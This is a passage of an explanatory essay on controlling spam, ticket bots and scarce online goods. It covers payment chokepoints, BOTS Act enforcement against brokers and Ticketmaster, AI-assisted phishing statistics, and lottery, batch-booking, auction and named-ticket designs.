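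Google said that Gmail users were sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. This is good evidence that senders complied with the rules, but weaker evidence that spam fell, because spammers can authenticate their domains too. The rules probably helped most by reducing impersonation and disciplining identifiable companies.

### Banks and hosting companies

A spammer who sells something has to collect the money. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced spam from the link in the message to the delivery of the goods, to see which services the business relied on. The researchers bought from the advertised sites, which let them identify the bank that processed each card payment. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software in the study.

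Spammers could replace most other parts of the operation cheaply. A new domain name cost a few dollars and took minutes to register. But to get a new merchant account, spammers had to persuade a bank to take on a risky customer, which could take weeks, and few banks were willing. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that banks issuing cards to Western customers could refuse the payments, even if the merchants' banks would not cooperate.

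In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues studied companies' attempts to cut off payments to sites selling counterfeits. A brand owner made a test purchase from a site, identified the merchant's bank and complained to the card network. The network could then fine the bank, which gave the bank a reason to close the merchant's account. Persistent complaints badly disrupted sales of counterfeit software, and some of the affiliate programs behind them shut down. Pharmacy sellers withstood the complaints better. Merchants responded by screening customers to keep test buyers out and by moving to other banks, so the method needs a brand owner willing to keep complaining. It costs that company very little compared with filtering billions of messages.

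Hosting was a chokepoint too, but a less durable one. A botnet may have hundreds of thousands of infected computers, but a handful of servers control them. In 2008 McColo, a California company, hosted the control servers of several large botnets. In November, after Brian Krebs of the Washington Post presented evidence to McColo's network providers, two of them disconnected it. Worldwide spam fell by somewhere between half and three-quarters almost overnight. By the following March it had returned to its earlier level, according to Google, because the operators had rebuilt their networks elsewhere.

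Losing a host and losing a bank differ mainly in how long it takes to find a replacement. Spammers needed months to recover from the loss of McColo, but could then spread their servers across more hosts. Banks that accept sellers of counterfeit goods are scarcer than hosts that don't vet their customers, and each new bank can be reported in turn.

Payment controls affect only spam that sells things by card. They don't stop phishing, in which a message tricks the reader into giving up a password or transferring money, or attachments that install malicious software. Levine describes today's spam as part of "one big blended threat" that includes both.

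### Spam in 2025 and 2026

In 2008, Kanich and colleagues cited an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day. Issues in Science and Technology gives a current figure of 160 billion. Different companies produce these estimates by different methods, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign of a fall. Spam's share of email has dropped from as much as 85% in the mid-2000s to just under half, though the earlier figure included viruses and other malicious mail.

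Most email spam goes unread. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Google can't count the spam it fails to recognize, but few people with an account at a large provider now spend much time deleting spam. Some spammers have moved to text messages, search results and social media, where the controls are different.

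Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated 51% of the spam that Barracuda's filters caught. The figure was 14% for attacks in which someone impersonates an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. These estimates are approximate because they rely on an automated detector, and they exclude messages that got past the filters.

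AI may not change ordinary spam much, because writing one advertisement and sending it a hundred million times was already cheap, and AI saves very little on each copy. The bigger change is in targeted phishing, which used to require a person to research each victim and write a plausible message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated this whole process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). In their 101-person trial, 54% of the people who received the AI's messages clicked the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for a generic phishing email. Models have improved a great deal since then.

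AI raises the expected return on spam by making each message more likely to succeed, without bringing back the cost of writing by hand. Filters that look for repeated wording are less effective when every message is unique. Authentication and sender reputation hold up better because they don't depend on the text, so good writing doesn't hide that a message comes from a week-old domain. They help much less when the attacker has broken into a real account with a good reputation.

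### The price of containment

Spam filters misfile some legitimate mail. The average user in 2004 received about 45 legitimate messages a day, so the 1% error rate that Liu and Camp took from vendors of the time meant roughly one misfiled message every two days. Losing a job offer does far more harm than receiving an extra advertisement for pills, and the sender often never finds out, since a message in a junk folder produces no error notice. Vendors could misfile less good mail by letting more spam through.

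Legitimate mail can also fail authentication. When a university forwards a graduate's mail to Gmail, the message arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the original sender's SPF list. A discussion list that adds a footer can break the DKIM signature. DMARC needs only one of the two checks to pass, but a message that is both forwarded and altered may fail both.

People who run small mail servers bear more of this burden. They have to configure the same records as a large company, may inherit a bad reputation from whoever used their internet address before, and send too little mail to build a good one quickly. If 95% of new senders are malicious, a receiver can reasonably treat all of them as suspects, but this strongly discourages the legitimate 5%. Many small operators give up and pay a large provider to handle their mail.

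Reiley and Rao found that economies of scale in fighting spam had helped concentrate email among several providers. More users report more spam, which improves the filters and attracts more users. The largest providers can now set conditions for nearly everyone who sends bulk email, as Google and Yahoo did in 2024, without any legislation, because senders can't realistically do without Gmail's users.

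Spam filtering has already caused political trouble. A 2022 study from North Carolina State University found that during the 2020 US election campaign, Gmail marked a larger share of Republican than Democratic campaign email as spam, while Outlook and Yahoo did the opposite. The study did not find that these differences were intentional. The Republican National Committee sued Google, which denied any bias, and a federal judge dismissed the case. Federal law gives providers wide protection when they block material they consider objectionable, so a campaign whose messages are marked as spam can do little except ask its supporters to check their junk folders.

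## Ticket bots and limits on how many tickets one buyer may take

A pharmacy spam message earned Storm's operators less than a thousandth of a cent, so they had to send hundreds of millions. A single concert ticket, by contrast, can earn a reseller several hundred dollars. Purchase limits restrict how many tickets a reseller can buy, but online they work only if each person has just one account.

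### Why resellers want the tickets

Organizers often set ticket prices below the market-clearing price, at which the number of tickets on sale equals the number people want to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Tickets for Live Entertainment Events* (2026) lists several reasons. A very high price can damage an artist's reputation or shut out poorer fans, and a full arena sells more merchandise and food.

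Suppose an arena with 10,000 seats charges $100 a ticket and would still sell out at $250. Each ticket is then worth about $150 more than its price, or $1.5 million over the whole arena. The organizer meant fans to get that benefit, but a reseller would like to collect it. Under a limit of six tickets, one reseller can make at most $900 before fees, but with 50 accounts they can make $45,000. Unlike an auction or a cap on resale prices, a purchase limit leaves the $150 difference in place, so resellers still have a reason to get around it.

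Box offices enforced ticket limits mostly through the queue. Anyone who had bought six tickets and wanted more had to go to the back of the line, so the clerk rarely needed to know who anyone was. Some resellers paid other people to stand in line, but for every six extra tickets, someone had to spend a morning there and get a place near the front. On a website, a buyer can come back seconds later under another name, and software can do so through many connections at once.

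### The Wiseguy prosecution

In 2010 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged four men behind Wiseguy Tickets, which had automated ticket buying. According to the indictment, the company had bought about 1.5 million tickets since 2002 and made more than $25 million, or roughly $17 a ticket. Its software opened thousands of connections when a sale began, got past the ticket site's CAPTCHAs and filled in buyers' details faster than any person could type. For one Bruce Springsteen concert in 2008, the company got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on sale to the public.

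No federal law dealt with ticket bots at the time, so the prosecutors relied on wire fraud and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The defendants replied that they had paid full price for every ticket on websites open to anyone, so the government was turning a breach of terms of use into a crime. EFF supported them on that point. The judge let the case proceed, and the company's two owners pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received probation.

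The prosecution ended Wiseguy's business but offered little guidance for others. The case ended in guilty pleas, so no jury or appeals court decided how far anti-hacking law applies to someone who buys too many tickets.

### What the BOTS Act forbids

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in December 2016. The Act bans circumventing a security measure or other technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted limits or its rules for online ordering. It also bans selling a ticket obtained that way if the person selling it took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It does not otherwise ban resale or limit resale prices.

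The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the BOTS Act. WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $53,000 each time a broker exceeds a ticket limit.

The federal government brought no cases under the Act in its first four years. In 2021 the FTC sued three brokers that had used automated buying software and hundreds of fictitious accounts, and they agreed to pay $3.7 million. The FTC brought no more cases until August 2025, five months after President Trump directed it in an executive order to "rigorously enforce" the Act.

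### One buyer, many accounts

Recent cases show how a buyer can exceed a ticket limit by using many accounts that each stay within it. According to the FTC, Elite Events, a Georgia broker that also called itself Smart Scalpers, used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a six-ticket limit. The total was 46 times the limit for one buyer, but the average was 3.7 tickets per account, so a control that checked each account separately would not have flagged the average one.

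Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, came closer to using its full allowance. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes 49 accounts that bought 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert, an average of 5.6 per account, also under a limit of six. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025), filed against Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, alleges that another, unnamed broker averaged 7.9 tickets per account across 1,075 accounts under a limit of eight. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports a similar allegation against REPS & Company of San Diego.

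The last column below shows how many people each buyer would have needed at a box office if each person had bought the maximum number of tickets.

| Concert and buyer | Limit | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallica, Elite Events | 6 | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 47 |
| Taylor Swift, Key Investment Group | 6 | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 46 |
| Bruce Springsteen, Key Investment Group | 4 | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 | 383 |
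| Travis Scott, unnamed broker | 8 | 1,075 | 8,518 | 7.9 | 1,065 |
| Beyoncé, REPS | 4 to 8 | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 | at least 953 |

Unlike the others, the Springsteen purchase exceeded even the limit for a single account. At four tickets each, 277 accounts could have bought 1,108, so at least 422 of Key's tickets were over the limit. The FTC did not explain how this happened. Ticketmaster's site stopped buyers from selecting too many tickets in one transaction, so some accounts must have bought more than once, and the checks that should have caught them either failed or weren't running.

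Extra accounts cost little compared with the resale profit they make possible. Key opened many accounts under invented names and bought others from the public. It put up flyers in Baltimore offering $5 to anyone who opened an account and handed over the password, plus $5 to $20 whenever that account received a code for an early sale. An account with one code therefore cost at most $25, or about $4.50 per ticket, given the average number of tickets bought per account for the Swift concert. Key resold those tickets for an average of $437 more than it had paid.

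Key made far less on most tickets. Over 18 months it bought about 321,000 tickets to concerts and other performances at an average of $146 and resold them for an average of $163, before paying for staff and accounts. Its 2,280 tickets to Swift's tour were less than 1% of these but brought in $1.2 million above cost, equivalent to about a fifth of the $5.7 million it made on all of them. One would expect this if the profit comes mainly from underpricing. It also suggests that better controls at a few very popular events would reduce brokers' profits more than spreading effort equally across all events.

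### Brokers who say they never used bots

Key's main defense was that the Act didn't apply to it. PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics* reports that a company representative objected to the agency treating standard internet browsers as unlawful software. It also reports that Key maintained that Congress had aimed the law at malicious software and that the company had never used bots. Key had sued the FTC in July 2025, a month before the agency sued it, arguing that the government's interpretation would cover standard practices throughout the resale business. Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations* reports that Key also alleged the FTC had sent it a draft complaint minutes after the executive order came out.

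The law's name gives this argument some support, but its prohibition covers anyone who circumvents a technological control and doesn't mention automation. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss the case and rejected Key's argument that it was immune because it didn't use bots (Koenig, 2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*). At that stage a judge assumes the FTC's claims are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the FTC still has to prove the allegations.

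Under a narrower reading, the Act would have applied to few cases. Elite employed hundreds of people to buy tickets, many of them abroad, and REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines. The brokers used software to run many accounts at once and to make purchases seem to come from different places, but people did at least some of the buying. Because each company could pose as many customers, it didn't need to buy as fast as Wiseguy had.

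Key has a better argument in an email that the FTC attached to its complaint. In February 2024, when Key already knew it was under investigation, someone using one of its invented names admitted to Ticketmaster that they had bought 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert through 19 accounts, despite a limit of six, and asked it to cancel them. A support agent replied that the limit applied "per account," so purchases made with different accounts and cards were within the guidelines.

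Ticketmaster's written policy contradicted the support agent's reply. It required each account to belong to a unique individual and prohibited using several accounts to exceed a limit. One agent can't change the policy, and Key may well have written in the hope of getting such an answer. But the reply makes it harder to argue that everyone in the business understood the rule the same way.

The FTC also alleged that Key ignored earlier warnings. One of its executives had signed a settlement with Washington State in 2018 over software that evaded Ticketmaster's controls. In 2021 a card issuer told Key that it would close the company's accounts if it suspected violations of the BOTS Act. In 2022 an examination commissioned by one of Key's banks raised questions about the company's use of thousands of invented identities. Banks had noticed the pattern well before the government sued. Brokers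 who need thousands of card numbers depend on the companies that issue them, so card issuers could be a chokepoint for ticket resale, much as merchants' banks were for counterfeit software.

### Large penalties and small payments

The Act's maximum fines could deter brokers even if the chance of being fined were small. Key bought 15 or more tickets to each of 3,261 events. If a court counted each event as one violation, the maximum fine would be about $173 million, or 30 times the $5.7 million that Key made above cost on those events. In Becker's model, a fine that large deters a broker who thinks the chance of having to pay it is more than about one in 30. There were three federal cases in more than eight years, so brokers could reasonably have thought the chance was lower.

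Brokers who lose these cases often can't pay the penalties. The FTC filed its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Elite on July 27, 2026, together with a settlement. The settlement imposed more than $10.7 million in penalties on the company and its two owners, but suspended the rest once they had paid $300,000, because they couldn't afford the full amount. They will owe all of it if they lied about their finances.

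Elite had exceeded the limits at more than 2,400 events, so the payment was no more than $125 an event. Even a $50 markup on the Metallica tickets would have brought in $13,850. The settlement's permanent restrictions probably matter more than the money. Elite's owners may not use multiple accounts to get around a limit, and they may buy tickets only with a card or account in one of their names. That last condition lets a seller count these two buyers' purchases by the name on the card, which restores something like the box office queue.

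The Justice Department filed the largest case so far, against REPS, on October 15, 2026 (Alston, 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*). Other accounts, including Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026), name the FTC as a plaintiff too. The government alleges that since 2022 REPS has spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets to at least 83,500 events, and has made at least $120.8 million on high-demand shows. That would be almost four million tickets a year. For comparison, about 122 million people attended concerts in the United States in 2024, although REPS's total may include other kinds of events.

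The complaint also describes an internal guide called the "Error Bible" that helped REPS's workers deal with Ticketmaster's restrictions. WSOC-TV reported that REPS had not publicly responded two days after the suit. If the allegations are true, ten years of the BOTS Act did not stop one broker from building a business on this scale.

### What Ticketmaster earns from resale

The company that sells the tickets is mostly responsible for enforcing purchase limits. Ticketmaster handles about 80% or more of ticketing for major concert venues, and it also runs a resale marketplace. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster let brokers exceed the limits because it profited from their resales.

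Ticketmaster collects a fee when it first sells a ticket. If a broker then resells that ticket on its site, Ticketmaster takes 5% to 8% of the resale price from the broker and 17% to 23% from the new buyer, according to the FTC. On a $200 resale, Ticketmaster receives $44 to $62 that it would not have received if a fan had bought the ticket first and gone to the show. Its resale fees came to $3.7 billion from 2019 through 2024.

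Much of the FTC's evidence comes from Ticketmaster's own documents. A 2018 slide listed five brokers who were breaking the company's rule against fictitious accounts on a large scale. Together they controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 concert tickets. Two of the five were Key and REPS, which the government sued seven and eight years later, respectively, so they were evidently not hard for Ticketmaster to spot. On the same slide, Ticketmaster estimated that removing the five brokers' concert tickets from resale would cost it a little under $1 million in operating income, and warned of a "serious negative economic impact" from applying an eight-ticket limit across the board.

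In early 2020 the company calculated that enforcing a limit of a few tickets per concert on every broker would remove more than five million tickets a year from its resale site, 55% of the brokers' supply. Annual revenue would fall by nearly $220 million and operating income by more than $26 million. The lost operating income is the better measure of the company's incentive, since much of the revenue would have gone on costs, and it comes to only about $5 a ticket. The potential loss has probably grown since then, as Ticketmaster resold 3.8 million concert tickets in 2019 and more than 20 million in 2024.

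Ticketmaster also gave high-volume brokers a program called TradeDesk, which gathered tickets from many accounts for resale. According to a 2018 presentation, the average TradeDesk user had about 200 Ticketmaster accounts. The company could therefore see which accounts belonged to the same user, which a seller needs to know to enforce a limit per person. It considered using this information against brokers and concluded that strict enforcement would "crush" their inventory. Ticketmaster has since shut TradeDesk down, according to Complete Music Update's *BOTS Act definitely applies to Ticketmaster in FTC case* (2026).

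The most damaging allegation concerns identity checks. The FTC's press release said that in 2021 Ticketmaster "opted against" using third-party identity verification because it was "too effective." The complaint differs slightly. It alleges that Ticketmaster did introduce the checks, which blocked accounts with fake details, and that brokers complained in online forums. An employee then allegedly told executives that the company had turned the system down "for now since it was too effective." This is arguably worse than never trying the checks, because the company had seen them work.

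Identity checks also have a limit, which one of Ticketmaster's engineers described in an email to an executive. One reseller hired 1,000 college students to buy eight tickets each, and another created 1,000 fake accounts to do the same. The company accepted the first as a legitimate broker and treated the second as a scalper. The engineer pointed out that the result for fans was the same, because in each case one person ended up with 8,000 tickets to resell. An identity check would stop the fake accounts, but the students would pass it because they are real people. Stopping both resellers would require some control over who may use or resell a ticket after the sale.

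### Live Nation's defense

Live Nation denies wrongdoing. In its motion to dismiss the case, it argued that it isn't a seller of resale tickets under the Act and doesn't circumvent anything itself, even if it has let others do so. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped write the Act, asked to file a brief saying that the Act's text clearly applies to platforms that knowingly help scalpers. One senator's account, nine years later, is weak evidence of what Congress meant, but the Act does cover anyone who sells tickets they should have known were obtained illegally.

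A federal judge in California denied Ticketmaster's motion to dismiss the FTC's ticket resale lawsuit in September 2026. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reported that the case would move to discovery, in which the company must hand over internal records. Ticketmaster called the suit "misguided" and predicted that it would fail.

Live Nation filed its full answer in October, with 16 defenses. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, quotes the company's claim that the FTC wants to "flip the Act on its head." Live Nation argues that Congress wrote the law to protect ticket sellers' controls, and that in earlier cases the FTC treated Ticketmaster as the company whose controls brokers had evaded. It blames independent scalpers for any harm to fans. It also says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting scalpers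 since 2010, lobbied for the BOTS Act and acted in good faith.

Several of Live Nation's defenses are constitutional or concern the FTC's authority. The company argues that terms such as "circumvent" are too vague to give a ticketing platform fair notice of what is illegal, and that the government has singled it out for unequal treatment. It also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Live Nation says the FTC is trying to regulate the whole resale market without that authorization.

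Live Nation warns that if platforms become liable whenever a broker gets past their controls, they will have reason to drop purchase limits altogether. The Act applies only where a seller has controls to circumvent, so a company with no limits and no defenses against bots would face no liability under it. Live Nation says platforms might also close their resale sites, which would push fans toward sellers who can't confirm that a ticket is genuine.

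This is a weakness in the law, but the warning goes further than the FTC's theory. Under the Act, a platform whose defenses were beaten by a scalper is liable only if it sells the resulting ticket and either took part in the evasion, could control it, or knew or had reason to know about it. A company could keep its limits and refuse to list tickets from brokers it has caught evading them. The FTC also points out that Live Nation has called for stricter enforcement of the Act against resale sites, arguing that they should know when brokers obtained tickets illegally.

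Artists usually set the limits and would probably object if Ticketmaster dropped them. But many couldn't easily go elsewhere because of its market share, so their objections might not be enough. A loss would more likely lead platforms to avoid collecting the kind of information TradeDesk provided, since it is harder to prove that a company should have known something if it never looked. Congress could remove the incentive to do either by requiring large sellers to check for linked accounts whether or not they post a limit.

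The Maryland and California rulings against the defendants have not settled whether the FTC's account is accurate. The agency chose which emails to quote, and discovery may show that executives had other reasons for holding back, such as the risk of blocking genuine fans. In late November, *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) still listed the BOTS Act case among those the company will face in 2027.

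### Two counts of blocked bots

Besides the money, Live Nation's main evidence of good faith is the number of bot attempts it blocks. In its October answer, it said Ticketmaster had blocked nearly 260 million a day in 2025. In a statement supporting changes to ticketing law, it put the figure at 566 million a day for the last quarter of that year, 15 times as many as three years earlier.

Both figures could be right. If 260 million is the average for the whole year, then the first three quarters averaged about 158 million a day and the number more than tripled in the fourth quarter. But Live Nation hasn't published a definition of an "attempt," so the two figures may count different things.

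Even a consistent count would be a poor measure of who gets the tickets. Ticketmaster sold about 346 million tickets with fees in 2025. At the higher rate, it blocked more attempts than that in 15 hours, so most of those attempts can't each correspond to a ticket that a fan would otherwise have lost. One program can try thousands of times for the same seat, and it may try more often because the site keeps refusing it. The count also leaves out every bot that succeeded, along with Key's and REPS's workers if the system classified them as ordinary customers.

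Live Nation also says that it rejects 99.7% of the 25 million attempts to open an account each day. The remaining 0.3% is 75,000 new accounts a day, or about 27 million a year. If 1% of those were fake, brokers would gain 270,000 accounts a year, more than 40 times as many as the five brokers held in 2018. Some of the rejected applicants may have been real people, but the company doesn't estimate how many.

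Such counts can show how heavy the traffic is and, if the method stays the same, whether it is growing. To find out whether a purchase limit works, a seller has to group each buyer's accounts and add up the tickets. Ticketmaster made this kind of estimate before the pandemic, when it forecast that more than half of the concert tickets that brokers listed on its site in 2020 would be over the limit.

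## Sneakers, appointments and tickets: draws, auctions and resale caps

A purchase limit fails when the seller can't tell which accounts belong to the same buyer. Some sellers have therefore changed how they allot scarce goods instead of trying to detect bots. In a draw, speed gives a buyer no advantage. Auctions aim to reduce the reseller's profit, as do resale caps, which set a legal maximum price for a resold ticket.

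### Sneaker bots and draws

Nike, Adidas and other brands release some sneakers in small numbers and price them well below what collectors would pay. As with tickets, online sales removed the queue that had held resellers back. A bot can choose a size, fill in the address and pay before a person finishes the first step. *"Stopping Grinch Bots" Act Introduced to Ban the Use of Sneaker Bots* (Michael, 2021) describes explosive growth in bots and in "cook groups," whose members share tips and tools for upcoming releases.

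Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed the Stopping Grinch Bots Act, which would extend the BOTS Act's approach from tickets to online retail. The 2021 version covered only automated tools, according to ProPublica's *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2021* (2021). The latest version would forbid anyone to knowingly circumvent the controls that enforce a retailer's purchasing rules, so a reseller could not escape it by hiring people to buy by hand, according to Office of Rep. Paul Tonko's *Stopping Grinch Bots* (2025). Senators introduced versions in late 2021, 2023 and 2025. Each went to committee, and none has become law. If one had passed, the FTC would have had to police all of online retail, and it has rarely enforced even the BOTS Act.

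Nike and Adidas could change how they sold sneakers without a new law. For many sought-after releases, their apps now run draws, in which customers enter during a set period and the company picks winners at random.

Suppose a brand has 1,000 pairs of sneakers that would each resell for $100 above the retail price, and 20,000 fans want one. In a first-come sale, a fast enough bot with enough accounts could take every pair. In a draw, a reseller with one account has the same 5% chance as each fan. But a reseller with 5,000 accounts has a fifth of the 25,000 entries and can expect to win 200 pairs, for a profit of $20,000 before the cost of the accounts.

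The number of fake entries depends on what each one costs. If only fans enter, each entry has a 5% chance at a $100 resale profit and is worth $5, so resellers have no reason to take part if an entry costs more than that. If an entry costs 50 cents, competing resellers will keep adding accounts until the average entry earns only 50 cents. The release offers $100,000 in total resale profit, so they stop when the draw has about 200,000 entries. Fans then hold a tenth of the entries and win about 100 of the 1,000 pairs.

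A draw therefore needs a check that each person enters only once. The check can be imperfect, as long as it raises the cost of a fake entry above $5. The seller also has to find and close fake accounts between releases, because an account that costs $5 to set up but survives ten draws costs only 50 cents a draw.

Even perfect checks on who enters a sneaker draw would not stop resale, because winners can sell the shoes to anyone. The checks would spread the profit among thousands of winners instead of a few bot owners. The draw might also attract people who don't want the shoes, because entering takes a minute instead of a morning in line.

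### Booking appointments in batches

Public offices can run draws more easily, because applicants must appear in person with identification. Yet many offices give appointments to whoever books first, and identity checks have not kept resellers out. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) explained why in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, which the American Economic Review published in 2021. A reseller's software books every slot as soon as it appears, using invented names. Once a customer has paid, the software cancels one booking, which reopens the slot, and instantly rebooks it in the customer's real name.

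People paid resellers up to $500 for free appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. In Beirut, demand rose in 2014 as Syrian refugees applied for visas. The German Foreign Office tried delaying the return of canceled slots, adding slots and outsourcing the service, but resellers stayed in business.

Hakimov and colleagues proposed batch processing. The office collects applications for a day, accepts one per identity, and holds a lottery if applications outnumber slots. A canceled slot goes into the next day's batch instead of straight back onto the website.

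If four slots are drawn at random among five applicants, each applicant has an 80% chance. Someone who applies through a reseller has the same chance but also pays a fee, so there is no reason to use one. The reseller could add 95 fake applications, but this would cut everyone's chance to 4%, including the customer's. The reseller would win about four slots, almost all in the names of people who don't exist, and couldn't transfer those to a customer.

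The batch system needs both the lottery and the ban on changing the name on a booking. If winners could change the name, resellers could flood the lottery with fake applications and sell the slots they won. If the office banned name changes but kept first-come booking, people would give a reseller their details in advance, knowing that resellers' software would take every slot.

One theoretical loophole is that a reseller could threaten to flood the lottery unless somebody buys, and one applicant might pay to prevent it. The threat would be profitable only if a single sale covered all the reseller's costs, which the economists considered unrealistic.

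An experiment at the Technical University of Berlin tested the system on 240 people in 40 groups of six. One person in each group played the reseller and the other five were potential customers. An appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to a customer who needed one. Every round had four slots. All five customers needed one in half the rounds, and only three did in the other half. The reseller could stay out of the market or pay 150 points to enter, set a price and choose how many slots to request. Each group played 40 rounds and changed booking systems every ten.

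The results below come from the last five rounds under each set of conditions, when everyone had some experience. The payoffs for high demand are adjusted for the one person in five who had to miss out.

| Booking system | Demand | Resellers who entered | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come | High | 79% | 37 points |
| First-come | Low | 47% | 55 points |
| Batches | High | 20.5% | 69 points |
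| Batches | Low | 7.5% | 74 points |

Resellers made money only under first-come booking with high demand, and even then they averaged about 23 points a round instead of the 70 that the theory predicted. This was partly because applicants refused about a quarter of the offers priced below what the slot was worth to them. Some may have been punishing the reseller.

Every group started with first-come booking and went through the whole sequence twice. Most resellers returned when first-come booking did, which suggests that they hadn't dropped out because they were tired or had lost money. Some also tried flooding the batches. That left some slots unused, but it didn't make applicants more likely to buy in the next round, whereas booking every slot in the first-come system did.

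The experiment is good evidence that people understand the incentives, but weaker evidence about a real office, because the computer made any slot booked under a false name worthless. FIFA used a similar draw for tickets to the 2018 World Cup, and scalping continued. Hakimov and colleagues blamed the lack of identity checks at stadium gates. Organizers often announce these checks but rarely carry them out.

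Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, recommended that French prefectures, where foreigners apply for residence permits, process appointment requests in batches, and suggested collecting them for a week at a time. A prefecture would then know how many people wanted appointments, and unsuccessful applicants would have proof that they had tried, which they need if they ask a court to order an appointment.

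Some people will lose repeatedly, though. With a 20% chance of winning each week, about one person in nine would still have no appointment after ten weeks, and their residence permit may expire in that time. Hakimov and colleagues suggested giving people an extra lottery entry for each period they have waited.

### Ticketmaster's auctions

An auction removes the reseller's profit without the seller having to identify the bidders. Ticketmaster introduced auctions in 2003, mostly for the best seats at a concert. Bidding lasted several days. The highest bidder got the best seats, the next-highest got the next best, and each winner paid their own bid.

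In *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, Bhave and Budish (2017) studied 576 concerts from 22 tours that began in 2007. Ticketmaster gave them the winning bids and the fixed prices of comparable seats. They collected eBay sales of tickets for the same concert, section and row, and deducted eBay's fees.

The auctioned tickets sold for an average of $274, within about $6 of their resale value. At the fixed price, which averaged $145, the gap would have been $136. Auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue from these seats. The most experienced 1% of bidders, presumably including many brokers, still made about $19 a ticket, a seventh of what they could have made buying at the fixed price.

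These figures come from artists who chose to hold auctions, and from about 97 tickets per concert, so the results might differ for a whole arena. Because winners paid their own bids, inexperienced bidders sometimes paid far more than they needed to. Bhave and Budish suggested instead charging everyone in a row the same price, set by the highest winning bid for the row behind.

Despite these results, auctions had almost disappeared by 2012. Bhave and Budish could only guess at the reasons. Fixed prices are simpler, and sellers had learned from resale data to set them closer to market value. The musical *Hamilton*, for example, began charging $849 for its best seats. Many people also find it distasteful to auction concert tickets. And Ticketmaster had expanded into resale, so sharing brokers' profits may have suited it better than eliminating them. Internal documents that the FTC later quoted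 in its lawsuit fit that last explanation, but they concern purchase limits and don't show why the auctions ended.

### Who loses when tickets sell at market price

In *Market design and live events* (2023), an American Economic Association interview about the study, Budish acknowledged that auctions do not clearly benefit consumers. A fan who would have been lucky enough to get a ticket for $50 has to pay $200 if that is its market price. Someone who would have bought from a reseller may save a little in fees, but most of the gain goes to the seller.

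How much fans lose from an auction depends on how many tickets brokers were getting. In the previous section's arena, charging $100 for seats worth $250 gave buyers a total benefit of $1.5 million. Ticketmaster estimated in 2011 that buyers resold about 20% of its tickets. At that rate, resellers collect $300,000 of the benefit and fans keep $1.2 million. An auction gives all of it to the organizer, so fans lose four times as much as resellers. But Ticketmaster has also said that brokers get as many as 90% of the tickets to some events. If they got 90% of this arena's tickets, fans would lose only $150,000 and resellers $1.35 million.

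This calculation treats fans as one group, so it leaves out the other half of the fairness objection. An auction allots tickets by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as enthusiasm. A student may care more about a concert than a banker does and still be unable to bid $250. Resale at market prices has the same effect, so an auction is no worse in this respect than a sale in which brokers take nearly everything. It is worse than a draw that gets cheap tickets to real fans, which works only if the winners can't easily resell them.

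### Names on tickets

In Budish's view, it makes economic sense either to charge the market price for tickets or to charge less and prevent resale by putting names on them, as airlines do. *Hamilton* did both. It charged market prices but also sold 46 seats a night for $10 through a lottery and barred the winners from reselling them.

For Miley Cyrus's 2009 tour, fans had to show the credit card they had used to buy their tickets at the venue entrance. Tickets to her previous tour had a face value of at most $64, but some had reached more than $2,000 on resale sites. The card rule stops a broker with a thousand accounts more effectively than a purchase limit does, because the broker can't attend as a thousand people. It also prevents the workaround that Ticketmaster's engineer noticed, in which a reseller hires real students to buy tickets.

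Checking everyone takes time and staff, so Hakimov and colleagues raised the possibility of checking a few people at random and turning away anyone whose name doesn't match. A small number of checks probably wouldn't be enough. If a resold ticket is worth $250 to a fan and the venue checks 5% of the audience, the risk lowers the ticket's expected value by only $12.50, so a reseller who paid $100 could still make $137.50. The venue would have to check 60% of the audience to eliminate the profit. A lower rate might deter fans who have to travel a long way or who dread being turned away in front of their friends.

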